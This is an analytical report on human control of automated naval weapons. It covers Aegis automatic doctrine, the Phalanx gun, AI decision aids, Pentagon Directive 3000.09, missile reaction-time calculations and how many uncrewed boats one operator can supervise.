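An anti-ship missile skimming in from the east meets all five conditions. An airliner at 35,000 feet fails the altitude test, even if its transponder is broken. But an American strike aircraft returning low and fast from the east with a faulty transponder also meets all five, and under Auto-Special the ship would fire at it. The crew could protect the pilot by routing friendly aircraft around that sector, narrowing the sector, or switching the statement to a setting that needs approval. Rerouting works only if the pilots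 know the route and keep to it, and the other two options weaken the defence against a missile.

Automatic fire moves the commander's decision to an earlier time. At launch, the software only checks whether a track matches a description. The captain used judgement earlier, first in approving that description and then in activating it under the conditions that day, including the ship's location and nearby aircraft. Leaving it active for the next six hours is also a decision, although the watch that takes over may not recognise it as one.

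Deciding early lets officers argue over a rule in harbour and test it against recorded air traffic, which they cannot do when a missile is a few miles away. But in harbour they cannot know which object will later meet the rule's conditions. A rule can be sensible when the captain approves it and dangerous a week later because a carrier has joined the group and its aircraft now return through the sector the rule covers.

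Aegis also has a physical safeguard, which Scharre describes as a "fire inhibit switch" that blocks the ship's weapons until someone turns a key. Automatic fire therefore requires at least two deliberate human acts beforehand: activating the rule and releasing the weapons.

### Guns that fire when enabled

Close-in guns leave people less to do. The Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun that American, British and many other warships carry as a last defence, has its radars and computer on its mount. In its automatic anti-air mode, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The radar tracks both the target and the bullets so that the computer can correct the aim during the burst. Firing 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

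Phalanx evaluates targets much more crudely than an Aegis doctrine statement does. It checks whether the object is approaching, whether its speed falls between set limits, and whether it could still turn to hit the ship. It does not use IFF, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong course at the wrong speed can qualify as a target. The crew guards against this mainly by choosing when to enable the gun. Against boats, operators normally aim the newer version with a camera and fire it themselves, because a boat's slower approach leaves more time and a hostile boat is harder to tell from an innocent one.

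Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show the risks of leaving a ship's defensive gun on standby and of letting it fire automatically. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar, during an Iraqi missile attack. According to a later Pentagon account, the Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in an automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri but injured no one. The two casualty counts don't show that automatic fire is safer, because the Missouri was heavily armoured and the Jarrett's gun might equally have hit a helicopter.

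### Tools that rank and tools that recommend

Aegis doctrine and Phalanx follow rules that people wrote. Newer decision aids use AI to help with the stages before firing. In the four-stage model, some of these aids support analysis by ranking threats, and others support the choice of action by recommending a weapon. Mistakes in a weapon recommendation are harder for a busy officer to undo, because the officer has to reject a plan as well as question a fact.

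The Royal Navy tested two decision aids aboard HMS Dragon and HMS Lancaster in 2021 during Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland. STARTLE, from the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and alerts operators to tracks that may be dangerous. Roke modelled it on the mammalian fear response. A fast neural network reacts to a possible threat, and slower reasoning then checks whether the alarm was justified. SYCOIEA, from the IT company CGI, goes further and suggests which weapon to use against each threat.

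The navy described this as its first use of AI at sea against live missiles. A sailor on Lancaster who used the software said that he identified missile threats faster than usual, sometimes before the rest of the operations room (the British name for the CIC). This is encouraging, but it is one user's impression. The navy's announcement gave no false-alarm rate and no comparison with a crew working unaided against the same targets. Its suggestion that SYCOIEA could match weapons to threats faster than an experienced operator is best read as a hope, and speed would not show that the matches were correct. Everybody aboard also knew that missiles were coming, so the crews had a rough idea of what to expect.

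In 2020, the Intelligent Ship project at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory divided £3 million among nine teams to develop software agents that would each handle part of a future warship and make decisions together, with or without a person. One agent, from Rolls-Royce, would manage the engines like an artificial chief engineer. If this agent tried to shut down an overheating engine while another called for full speed to open a gun's firing arc, a person or a rule would have to decide which aim took priority. The project explored such questions in simulation ashore, so its results concern how agents and people might cooperate but cannot show how a ship would fare in a real attack.

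American AI is arriving one level above individual ships, in the Maritime Operations Centers where fleet commanders and their staffs direct many ships. The Navy's 2024 Navigation Plan set out to have these centres ready at every fleet headquarters by 2027. Their staffs plan patrols and choose targets ashore over hours or days, while a CIC crew works in seconds. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools for this work, covering battle management, decision support and targeting. NDTV reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

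There are still few results from headquarters, and the best-known come from land. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, software that combines surveillance data and helps staff pick targets, could run its targeting with about 20 people. A comparable cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had around 2,000. The corps also hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and took no breaks, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm what the software shows, but it leaves little time to look for reasons it might be wrong.

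The Pentagon may also not monitor its own AI tools closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by Congress's auditors of ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and helping with tactical decisions. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the tool continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Even so, a decision aid can perform worse when the enemy changes tactics, and without monitoring the staff may not notice.

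### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department rewrote it in January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense found that the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapon developers but no major new limits.

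The 2023 version of the directive was probably still in force in early December 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set a 90-day deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and requires a review every year. No update had become public by early December, but the Pentagon could have replaced the directive quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

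Under the 2023 text, a weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it has to break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing, which actions are theirs, and how to switch functions on and off. Testing has to include an adversary who takes countermeasures. The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so developers have to address them.

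Three officials must agree at each of the directive's two senior reviews, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. More important for navies, the directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review altogether:

| Use | Conditions for skipping the senior review |
|---|---|
| Defending a crewed ship | An operator supervises; the targets are materiel; the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack |
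| Defending a deployed uncrewed vessel | An operator supervises; the targets are materiel |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator selects the targets, and no mode is intended to work autonomously |

Auto-Special and Phalanx fit the first row when they shoot at missiles. The directive treats a class or type of target as too general to count as a "specific target group", so a system that picks individual tracks out of a class is autonomous even if an officer wrote the rule it follows. Crewed aircraft are a harder case because they are equipment with people inside, and the directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate military dictionary. The exemption may not cover a captain who activates an automatic rule that could apply to crewed aircraft.

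The second row is looser than the first because it does not require the attack to be time-critical. An armed uncrewed vessel could therefore carry an automatic gun for its own defence without the senior review, provided that an operator can step in. On a destroyer, the gun's supervisor is aboard and can reach a switch, but the supervisor of an uncrewed vessel's gun may depend on a radio link, which an enemy planning to attack the vessel has a strong reason to jam first. The directive defines supervision by what the system's design allows, and does not state whether a gun remains "operator-supervised" after the link fails. The navy would have to decide beforehand whether the gun then stops or keeps firing.

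The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it mostly does not cover decision aids. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues instead that the chain of software that finds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This argument is persuasive when the software supplies nearly everything the approving officer knows. Applied widely, however, it could subject ordinary radar processing to a review meant for new weapons, so the definition would need to depend on how far the software narrows the officer's choice.

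### How far policy defines human control

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". Officials can defend the omission, since a gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that attacks vehicles should not need the same supervision. But it makes breaches hard to prove, because an officer who approves each shot and one who activated a rule days earlier can both claim an appropriate level of judgment.

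Allies use different terms that are hardly more exact. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares several of them. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and related British policy refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. Oversight can mean watching, control suggests being able to change the outcome, and responsibility may mean only taking the blame afterwards. Members of a multinational task group could comply with all of these texts and still disagree about whether a ship may fire automatically.

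A draft of the US defence bill for fiscal 2027 is more specific. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses. These provisions would be a real improvement because investigators could check each one. However, the bill would still allow automatic fire under supervision, and the office that would test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

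The June memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, and the correction could come too late, for example after a missile has hit an airliner.

Vague terms have already caused a dispute with a supplier. The AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on allowing any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). US policy does not prohibit such weapons, so the two positions are further apart than official assurances about human judgement might suggest.

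The Pentagon has given an assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The two are consistent if the critical decision is enabling the gun, or if the Pentagon meant only newer AI and not a rule-based system from the 1980s. Both readings are reasonable, but they imply very different roles for a sailor.

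### Should a person approve every shot?

Supporters of requiring a person to approve each shot argue that a person can notice what a rule leaves out. A tactical action officer (TAO) may know that a helicopter is overdue, hear a pilot's radio call, or find it odd that a supposed missile is climbing. Approval also ties each use of force to somebody who judged that particular target. It limits the damage from a bad rule or a false picture too, because a mistaken approval releases one salvo, whereas a system firing without approval can engage everything that matches the rule.

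Advocates of supervised automatic fire answer that the tactical action officer often has neither the time nor the information to do this. Several missiles may arrive together, and an officer who is studying one of them is ignoring the rest. If the officer can only press a button when the screen shows a threat, requiring approval delays the shot without adding any judgement. They can also point out that people approved the shots when USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988 and when USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024.

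Supporters of human control argue, with good reason, that crews who misread the tactical picture in a hurry need better displays and more time, and that an automatic system working from the same wrong identification would also have fired. Where human approval has become a formality, they say, a navy can often involve people earlier, for instance by having officers identify distant tracks before they become urgent. Defenders of automatic fire accept much of this but note that a sea-skimming missile may already be urgent when it first appears.

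A simple calculation shows where they really differ. Let *p* be the probability that a track which meets the automatic rule is hostile, and *d* the extra chance that a hostile missile hits the ship because the crew waited for approval. Let *r* be the share of wrong shots that an approving officer would prevent. If a hit on the ship and a wrong shot are equally costly, and the officer never rejects a real missile, automatic fire does less expected harm when *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *r*. That is the same as

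*p* > *r* / (*r* + *d*).

| Extra risk from waiting (*d*) | Wrong shots the officer prevents (*r*) | Automatic fire is better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 83% |
| 20% | Half | 71% |
| 2% | All | 98% |

The figures are illustrative, but they show why the same officer might sensibly choose automatic fire off a hostile coast and require approval near a busy airport. War raises *p*, and a fast missile at short range raises *d*. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, lowers *r* and so weakens the case for requiring approval. A wrong shot can also be far worse than taking a hit. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold in the first row rises from 83% to 98%.

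The best policy for a crewed warship is probably to fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles when an attack is likely, but to require a person's approval before firing at anything that might have people in it. Aegis already allows this. An enemy can exploit the policy by flying a missile to look like an aircraft, or by sending many cheap drones to use up the ship's interceptors, since an automatic rule will fire an expensive missile at any target that meets its criteria. Officers therefore still have to watch what the system is shooting at and be ready to change the rule.

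A much stronger presumption in favour of human approval makes sense for an uncrewed vessel defending only itself, because waiting endangers no one aboard and shooting down a friendly aircraft is worse than losing a $40 million hull. If the vessel is screening a crewed ship, lives again depend on how fast it fires. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. Exercises against expected missiles can provide some of that confidence, but most of it would have to come from trials in which the attackers are free to deceive the system and friendly aircraft sometimes appear in the wrong place.

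## How much time a missile attack leaves for a human decision

An officer who has to approve each shot needs time to look at the track. That time is limited when a missile flies just above the waves, because the ship's radar cannot detect it until it comes over the horizon. The calculation below gives a rough estimate of the seconds remaining, using illustrative inputs that do not describe any particular ship or missile.

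### From the horizon to the last useful launch

The rule that gives the range of a direct radio link also gives *D*, the greatest distance at which the radar can detect the missile. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, *D* is about 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or 24.7 kilometres. Because *D* depends on the square roots of the heights, a taller mast that raises the radar to 25 metres adds only 4.1 kilometres.

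The officer does not get the whole of the missile's flight over that distance. The ship first has to build a track good enough to shoot at, and the interceptor has to fly out. If the ship wants to hit the missile at distance *R*, the time left for deciding is

(*D* − *R*) / missile speed − *R* / interceptor speed − tracking time.

Suppose that *R* is 5 kilometres, the interceptor averages 800 metres per second and tracking takes 10 seconds:

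| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from the horizon to 5 km | 65.7 s | 23.2 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 6.3 s | 6.3 s |
| Less tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a decision | about 49 s | about 7 s |

These speeds are roughly Mach 0.9 and Mach 2.5. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text on the combat system of American carriers and amphibious ships, gives Mach 0.9 for subsonic anti-ship missiles and more than Mach 2 for supersonic ones. The faster missile would reach the ship 29 seconds after crossing the horizon. A U.S. Navy budget document similarly gives less than 30 seconds between the first chance to detect such a missile and its impact.

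Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), engineers who helped to design that combat system, allowed less time in *Integrated Ship Defense*. They assumed a horizon of 10 nautical miles and a missile travelling half a nautical mile per second, so that it hits after 20 seconds. They estimated that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds and concluded that nobody could approve the shot in time. With their horizon and speed, the formula above gives about minus 2 seconds, so even an instant decision would come too late for an interception at 5 kilometres. The ship would have to track the missile faster or accept a closer interception.

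Faster tracking raises the risk of error, because each extra radar detection makes it less likely that a track is false. The system that Prengaman and colleagues describe fires automatically only when a track's score passes a set threshold. The rate of false actions allowed for automatic missile launches is one hundredth of the rate allowed when the software only recommends a shot, though the actual rates are secret. Officers can choose a more sensitive setting, which fires sooner but is more likely to fire at nothing or at the wrong thing. Taking the person out of the decision therefore saves time, but the software still needs some of that time to avoid mistakes.

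Delay also lets the missile get closer. In a textbook example from Boord and Hoffman, a missile at Mach 1 travels 3.43 kilometres towards the ship in the 10 seconds the defending system takes to react. At 850 metres per second it would travel 8.5 kilometres, about a third of the way from the horizon to the ship.

### When missiles arrive together

Suppose an officer needs 8 seconds to approve each engagement. If several subsonic missiles cross the horizon together, the officer can approve six engagements in the 49 seconds available. If the missiles are supersonic, even the first approval would come about a second too late. The officer can therefore be saturated while the ship still has plenty of interceptors.

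An officer who has time to approve six engagements may still be unable to stop six missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of success, firing one at each missile stops all six only 26% of the time. Firing three at each would raise this to 95%, and Prengaman and colleagues concluded that a ship typically needs about three engagements per missile, using the same weapon or different ones. If each engagement needed its own approval, six approvals would cover only two missiles.

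An officer can save time by approving two interceptors or a whole group of tracks at once, but will then have looked less closely at each track. Decoys help more, because one decoy can draw off several missiles. In an example from Prengaman and colleagues, a ship with two interceptors that each work 80% of the time has a 64% chance of stopping a pair of missiles. Adding decoys that fool each missile 60% of the time raises the chance to 92%. To speed up the use of close-in weapons, the Navy has also asked small businesses to propose AI software to coordinate them, according to Govly, a government-contracting site.

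A crew can also change modes during an attack. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes a fictional night attack on three amphibious ships in which the tactical action officers approve the early shots and leave the last ones to automatic fire. They can do this because they entered the rules earlier that evening. The story is an engineer's illustration, but the sequence makes sense, since people decide while they have time and the software takes over once time runs out. Whitely also concluded from the 1987 attack on USS Stark that a ship may need to respond instantly even when its country is not at war.

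Rich Calabrese, who managed Aegis for its maker, Lockheed Martin, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop" and described the operator's role as limited to vetoing the system's choices. Lockheed Martin has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the automation. The time available supports the claim for supersonic sea-skimmers and large salvoes, but not for a single subsonic missile.

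### An uncrewed picket ahead of the ship

An uncrewed vessel could give the officer more time by acting as a picket, a vessel posted ahead to give early warning. If it were 30 kilometres out, directly under the missile's path, with a radar at the same height as the ship's, it would detect the missile 30 kilometres farther from the ship. That would add 100 seconds against the subsonic missile and 35 seconds against the supersonic one, giving the officer about 149 or 42 seconds in total. In the supersonic case, the officer would have time for five approvals instead of none.

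Any delay in the link reduces the extra warning time by the same amount. If the report takes 5 seconds to arrive, the officer facing supersonic missiles can approve four engagements instead of five. The picket also helps in only one direction. If the missile comes in at right angles to the line between the two vessels, the ship's own radar detects it first.

The extra time from a picket's warning may be useful only for thinking. Bath (2020) explains in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* that early warning often identifies an object without giving its exact position and speed, and that networks can deliver data late, with errors or with gaps. Most weapons need a much more precise track before launch. The SM-6 missile can reach targets beyond the ship's horizon if it has suitable targeting data from elsewhere. Otherwise, the officer can decide early but has to wait to fire until the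 ship's own sensors are tracking the incoming missile.

The officer has this extra time only while the link survives jamming and only if he or she believes the report. An officer who waits for the ship's own radar to confirm the report again has only 49 or 7 seconds.

### What slow approval costs in Hughes's salvo equation

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, reduced an exchange of missiles between warships to a short equation. For the losses of the defending side, it reads

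Δ*B* = (*αA* − *b*₃*B*) / *b*₁.

Here *A* is the number of attacking ships and *α* the number of well-aimed missiles each one fires. *B* is the number of defending ships, *b*₃ the number of missiles each defender can destroy, and *b*₁ the number of hits that puts one defender out of action. Δ*B* is the number of defenders put out of action, though not necessarily sunk. Hughes estimated that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action.

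A fuller version of the model multiplies *b*₃ by the defender's "alertness", a number from 0 to 1, and slow approval can be modeled as lower alertness. In one example, three attackers each fire four subsonic missiles at two destroyers, and two hits put a destroyer out of action. Each destroyer has one officer with 49 seconds to approve engagements, and each approved engagement stops one missile.

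| Time per approval | Missiles each destroyer stops | Hits | Destroyers out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 s | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 s | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With four extra seconds per approval, the defenders go from losing no ships to losing both. In the last row, their alertness is 4/6, or 0.67. Hughes called such situations unstable because small differences change the outcome when ships carry a lot of firepower but can absorb few hits.

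The real effect would be less clear-cut, because the equation assumes that the defenders stop every missile until they reach their limit and that every missile after that hits. With interceptors that work 80% of the time and one shot at each missile, two or three of the twelve would probably get through even with the fastest approvals. The equation also assumes that the missiles are spread evenly among the ships, and it leaves out weapon range. Its basic form has no separate term for decoys, though later work such as CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* counts decoys and jamming as part of a ship's defensive power.

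The equation's most serious omission for judging human control is the harm done by a wrong shot. It doesn't include airliners or friendly aircraft, so faster approval can only improve the outcome it calculates. It also can't predict a battle, because nobody knows the necessary inputs beforehand. Hughes cites a 1990 thesis in which T. R. Beall found that simple models reproduced past battles well when he supplied what had actually happened, such as who opened fire and how often they hit.

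### Reaction times in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, which gave navies real reaction times to compare with such estimates. The destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in a deployment of almost eight months. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming towards them and within reach, and make sure nobody was on deck.

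These times fall between the 7 and 49 seconds calculated above, but the comparison is loose. A ballistic missile arrives from high up, so the horizon does not hide it in the same way, and the urgency comes from its speed. Robertson also did not say how much of the time went on human judgement. Other accounts are vaguer. gCaptain reported that the captain of the British destroyer HMS Diamond praised a crew that reacted "in a split second" to a ballistic missile, but the phrase was probably not meant as a measurement.

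The closest call involved a slower missile, which the destroyer USS Gravely shot down with its Phalanx gun about one mile away on 30 January 2024 (Tollast, 2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*). Houthi cruise missiles are thought to fly at around 1,100 kilometres per hour, close to the 300 metres per second used above, so this one was probably about five seconds from the ship. A subsonic missile should leave enough time for an earlier interception, but the public accounts do not explain why this one got so close.

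The Red Sea fighting provides less evidence about saturation. On 26 December 2023, USS Laboon and fighters from a nearby carrier shot down 12 drones and five missiles over 10 hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. Some may have arrived close together, but at that average pace an officer would have had no queue of approvals. After the Gravely incident, an analyst told Military Times (2024) that it remained to be seen how crews would cope if the Houthis managed to coordinate their salvoes.

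### Drones, boats and merchant ships

Slower threats leave more time to decide. Under the same assumptions, a drone flying 4 metres above the water at 50 metres per second would leave more than six minutes. A boat at 35 knots, with its highest point a metre above the water, would leave about 14 minutes. The crew can use that time to radio the contact, send a helicopter or compare the track with known traffic. Waiting adds little risk, so the case for automatic fire is much weaker.

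Time also lets the crew choose a cheaper weapon. CBS News reported that American ships sometimes used missiles costing as much as $4 million against drones worth about $10,000. Robertson's crew found that some targets were predictable enough for Carney's five-inch gun, which saved missiles for threats that needed them. An automatic rule could make the same choice, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

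Crews can have far more time to respond to surface vessels. Fortune (2024) reported that a Houthi uncrewed boat came within a "couple of miles" of American and commercial ships in January 2024 before it blew up. A boat travelling at 35 knots would cover two nautical miles in about three and a half minutes. In April 2026, according to CENTCOM, the destroyer USS Spruance disabled the engines of the merchant ship Touska only after warning it repeatedly over six hours.

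Slow threats can still overwhelm an officer if enough arrive at once. An officer who needs 8 seconds per approval can give about 47 in six minutes, too few for 60 drones arriving together. The crew may also notice a drone late, because small objects return weak radar echoes. A drone first detected at 8 kilometres leaves only 44 seconds, slightly less than the subsonic missile does. A captain might therefore reasonably allow automatic fire at drones that first appear close to the ship, and require approval for those the crew has been watching for several minutes.

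## How a few operators supervise many vessels

An uncrewed picket can give a ship's officers more time to decide, but somebody has to look after the picket. The US Navy now has too many small USVs for each to have a full-time operator, so it wants one person to supervise several. The number of boats one person can realistically supervise depends mainly on how much the boats can do by themselves and how often they need help.

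### From steering a boat to assigning a task

The Navy's control software for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship intended to carry uncrewed craft, offered three ways to drive a boat. In manual mode, the operator works the throttle and rudder. In vector mode, the operator sets a heading and speed, which the boat holds. In waypoint mode, the boat follows a route from one position on the chart to the next. Newer systems add a fourth, in which the operator assigns a task and software divides it among several boats.

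| Level | What the operator sets | What the operator mainly watches | What the operator must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Throttle and rudder | Video from the bow | How to steer around whatever is ahead |
| Vector | Heading and speed | Video and radar contacts | When to turn or slow down |
| Waypoint | A route | The boat's place on the chart, nearby contacts, alarms | Whether to pause or leave the route |
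| Task | A goal, an area and limits | Progress of the task and the state of each boat | Whether the software's plan still suits the mission |

Operators move between these levels during a mission and may lose track of which one a boat is in. *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013) describes an early test with six sailors in which the display did not show a boat's mode clearly enough. An operator who believes a boat is following its route when it is actually holding a heading may let it run aground.

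Suppose an operator supervises three boats at the task level and tells them to search 60 square nautical miles. The software might give each boat 20. If one boat stops, the software can give the other two 30 each within seconds. Cummings, How and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that such planners find routes and divide work faster than people do, but can be brittle when something unexpected happens. For example, if the stopped boat hit a mine, the new plan may send the others into the same minefield. The operator has to notice that and change the plan.

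Assigning tasks saves effort because one order can cover many boats. When each boat needs separate orders, the work grows in proportion to their number, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). The display has to change too. In *Development of Control Station Human-Machine Interface (CaSHMI) for Unmanned Systems*, Morrison, Ewart and colleagues describe a Navy design that organises the screen around missions. It shows summaries that the operator can open for detail, and keeps the status of the other vehicles in view while the operator works on one. Any summary can hide a problem, however, such as one boat slowly drifting out of its area while the screen reads "search 60% complete".

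Trials at sea have shown simple versions of this kind of supervision. MarineLink describes a demonstration for the Pentagon's Joint Staff in which one operator directed three MARTAC boats to swarm a target. During a 2026 exercise in the Philippines, Army boats navigated by themselves ahead of a supply vessel for about the last six miles to port and sent what they observed to soldiers ashore, according to Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026). Neither account mentions an opponent trying to interfere. Ukraine's attack boats do face such an opponent, and they still need a person to control them over a satellite link, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy is Using AI to Plan Out Drone Swarm Operations*.

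Some developers want operators to give tasks in ordinary language. *RiverVLN* (2026) reports on a small catamaran that carried out two such orders on the water. It stopped beside a particular building, and it found a bridge with three openings and stopped near the rightmost one. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that the company Scout AI used plain-language prompts to direct a ground vehicle and several aircraft on land without manual intervention. These trials make it plausible that an operator could direct a group of boats by voice or text, but they are weak evidence for a fleet because one used a single catamaran and the other took place on land. Giving orders faster would also not reduce how much the operator has to watch afterwards.

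### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate the fan-out, a measure that Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related to how long a robot keeps working by itself and how much attention it needs. The usual version of the formula is

vessels per operator ≈ *NT* / *IT* + 1.

*NT* is the neglect time, or how long a vessel can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. *IT* is the interaction time, or how long the operator must then spend helping it. If each vessel can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one operator can supervise an estimated 10/1 + 1 = 11 vessels. The operator helps one vessel, spends the next 10 minutes helping the other ten, and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

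Real operators cannot keep to such a perfect schedule. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list what the formula takes for granted: vehicles ask for help one at a time, the operator responds instantly, and the operator always turns to the vehicle that needs it. A more cautious version adds the time a vessel spends waiting, *WT*, to the denominator:

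vessels per operator ≈ *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

An attack shortens the time a boat can be left alone and lengthens the attention it needs. With illustrative figures, the estimate falls from 11 boats to 2:

| | Left alone | Attention needed | Waiting | Boats per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet transit, no waiting | 10 min | 1 min | 0 | 11 |
| Quiet transit, some waiting | 10 min | 1 min | 0.5 min | 7 |
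| Under attack | 2 min | 1.5 min | 0.5 min | 2 |

In quiet conditions, half a minute of waiting reduces the number of boats an operator can supervise by four. Under attack, waiting makes little difference because the formula gives only 2.3 boats even without it. Most of the drop between the two cases occurs because boats under attack need help five times as soon.

Even these numbers are too high, since an operator with 11 boats on the perfect schedule would never have a free second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the quiet case without waiting, seven boats would occupy 64% of the operator's time and eight would occupy 73%, so seven is a more sensible limit. Under attack, two boats would occupy 75%, which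 is slightly too much.

The longest waits often begin before the operator knows that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Accounting for waiting time cut the researchers' estimates of how many aircraft one person could manage by up to 67%, mainly because operators had not noticed that an aircraft needed attention. With more automation, when operators had to step in only for exceptions, the drop was still 36%, which would reduce 11 boats to 7. Everyone in the experiment supervised four aircraft, so the figures for other numbers come from the model, not observation.

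### Why demands that arrive together lower the limit

A low average workload does not rule out long waits for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated the load on one person helping ten laboratory robots that were learning to handle objects. On the most demanding task, each robot needed 42 seconds of help in a run of about 23 minutes, so ten robots would keep the person busy 31% of the time. The paper warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If all ten robots needed their 42 seconds at once, the last would wait more than six minutes.

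A laboratory robot can pause safely while it waits for an operator, but a boat at sea may be moving fast. Suppose an operator is comfortably supervising seven boats when all of them need help at once, and helping each one takes 1.5 minutes. The seventh boat waits 9 minutes. At 35 knots, it travels more than 5 nautical miles in that time, perhaps towards the shore or a friendly ship.

During an attack, several boats are likely to need an operator at once. Boats in the same area face the same jamming and the same enemy, and boats with the same software may fail in the same way. A satellite outage can affect the whole group. The waiting time in the formula therefore grows with each boat that joins the queue, and an enemy can lengthen it by choosing when to strike. A navy that staffs for the average workload will have too few operators during an attack.

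Osga and colleagues suggest easing the load by slowing the mission down, leaving one boat circling while the operator deals with the other, or having one boat follow the other along a path that the leader has shown to be clear. These methods are sensible in crowded waters, but under fire a circling boat is an easier target, and a follower may run into the same trap as its leader. Adding a second operator is probably better. Osga and colleagues cite research in which two-person teams did better when one person drove both vehicles and the other studied the sensor data than when each took one vehicle. But if both boats were in trouble, one would again have to wait while the driver dealt with the other.

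### Experiments with more than one vessel

The most relevant experiment for navies is by Osga and colleagues. In a simulator, 32 enlisted sailors, most of them from units due to operate USVs, took boats from a ship to a search area. On the way they had to report oil rigs and other contacts, avoid sailboats, and respond to engine alarms, in some cases within 10 seconds. Different sailors used different versions of the controls.

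| Correct actions | One boat, old controls | Two boats, old controls | Two boats, redesigned controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 86% | 65% | 89% |
| Avoiding collisions | 83% | 50% | Just under 84% |
| Responding to alarms | 58% | 33% | 95% |
| Sailors tested | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The published figure for alarms with two boats and the old controls is 38% in one place and 33% elsewhere, and both are poor. Each group had so few sailors that one or two weak operators could account for part of the difference between groups. The evidence that a second boat worsened performance is still convincing, because the decline appeared on every kind of task.

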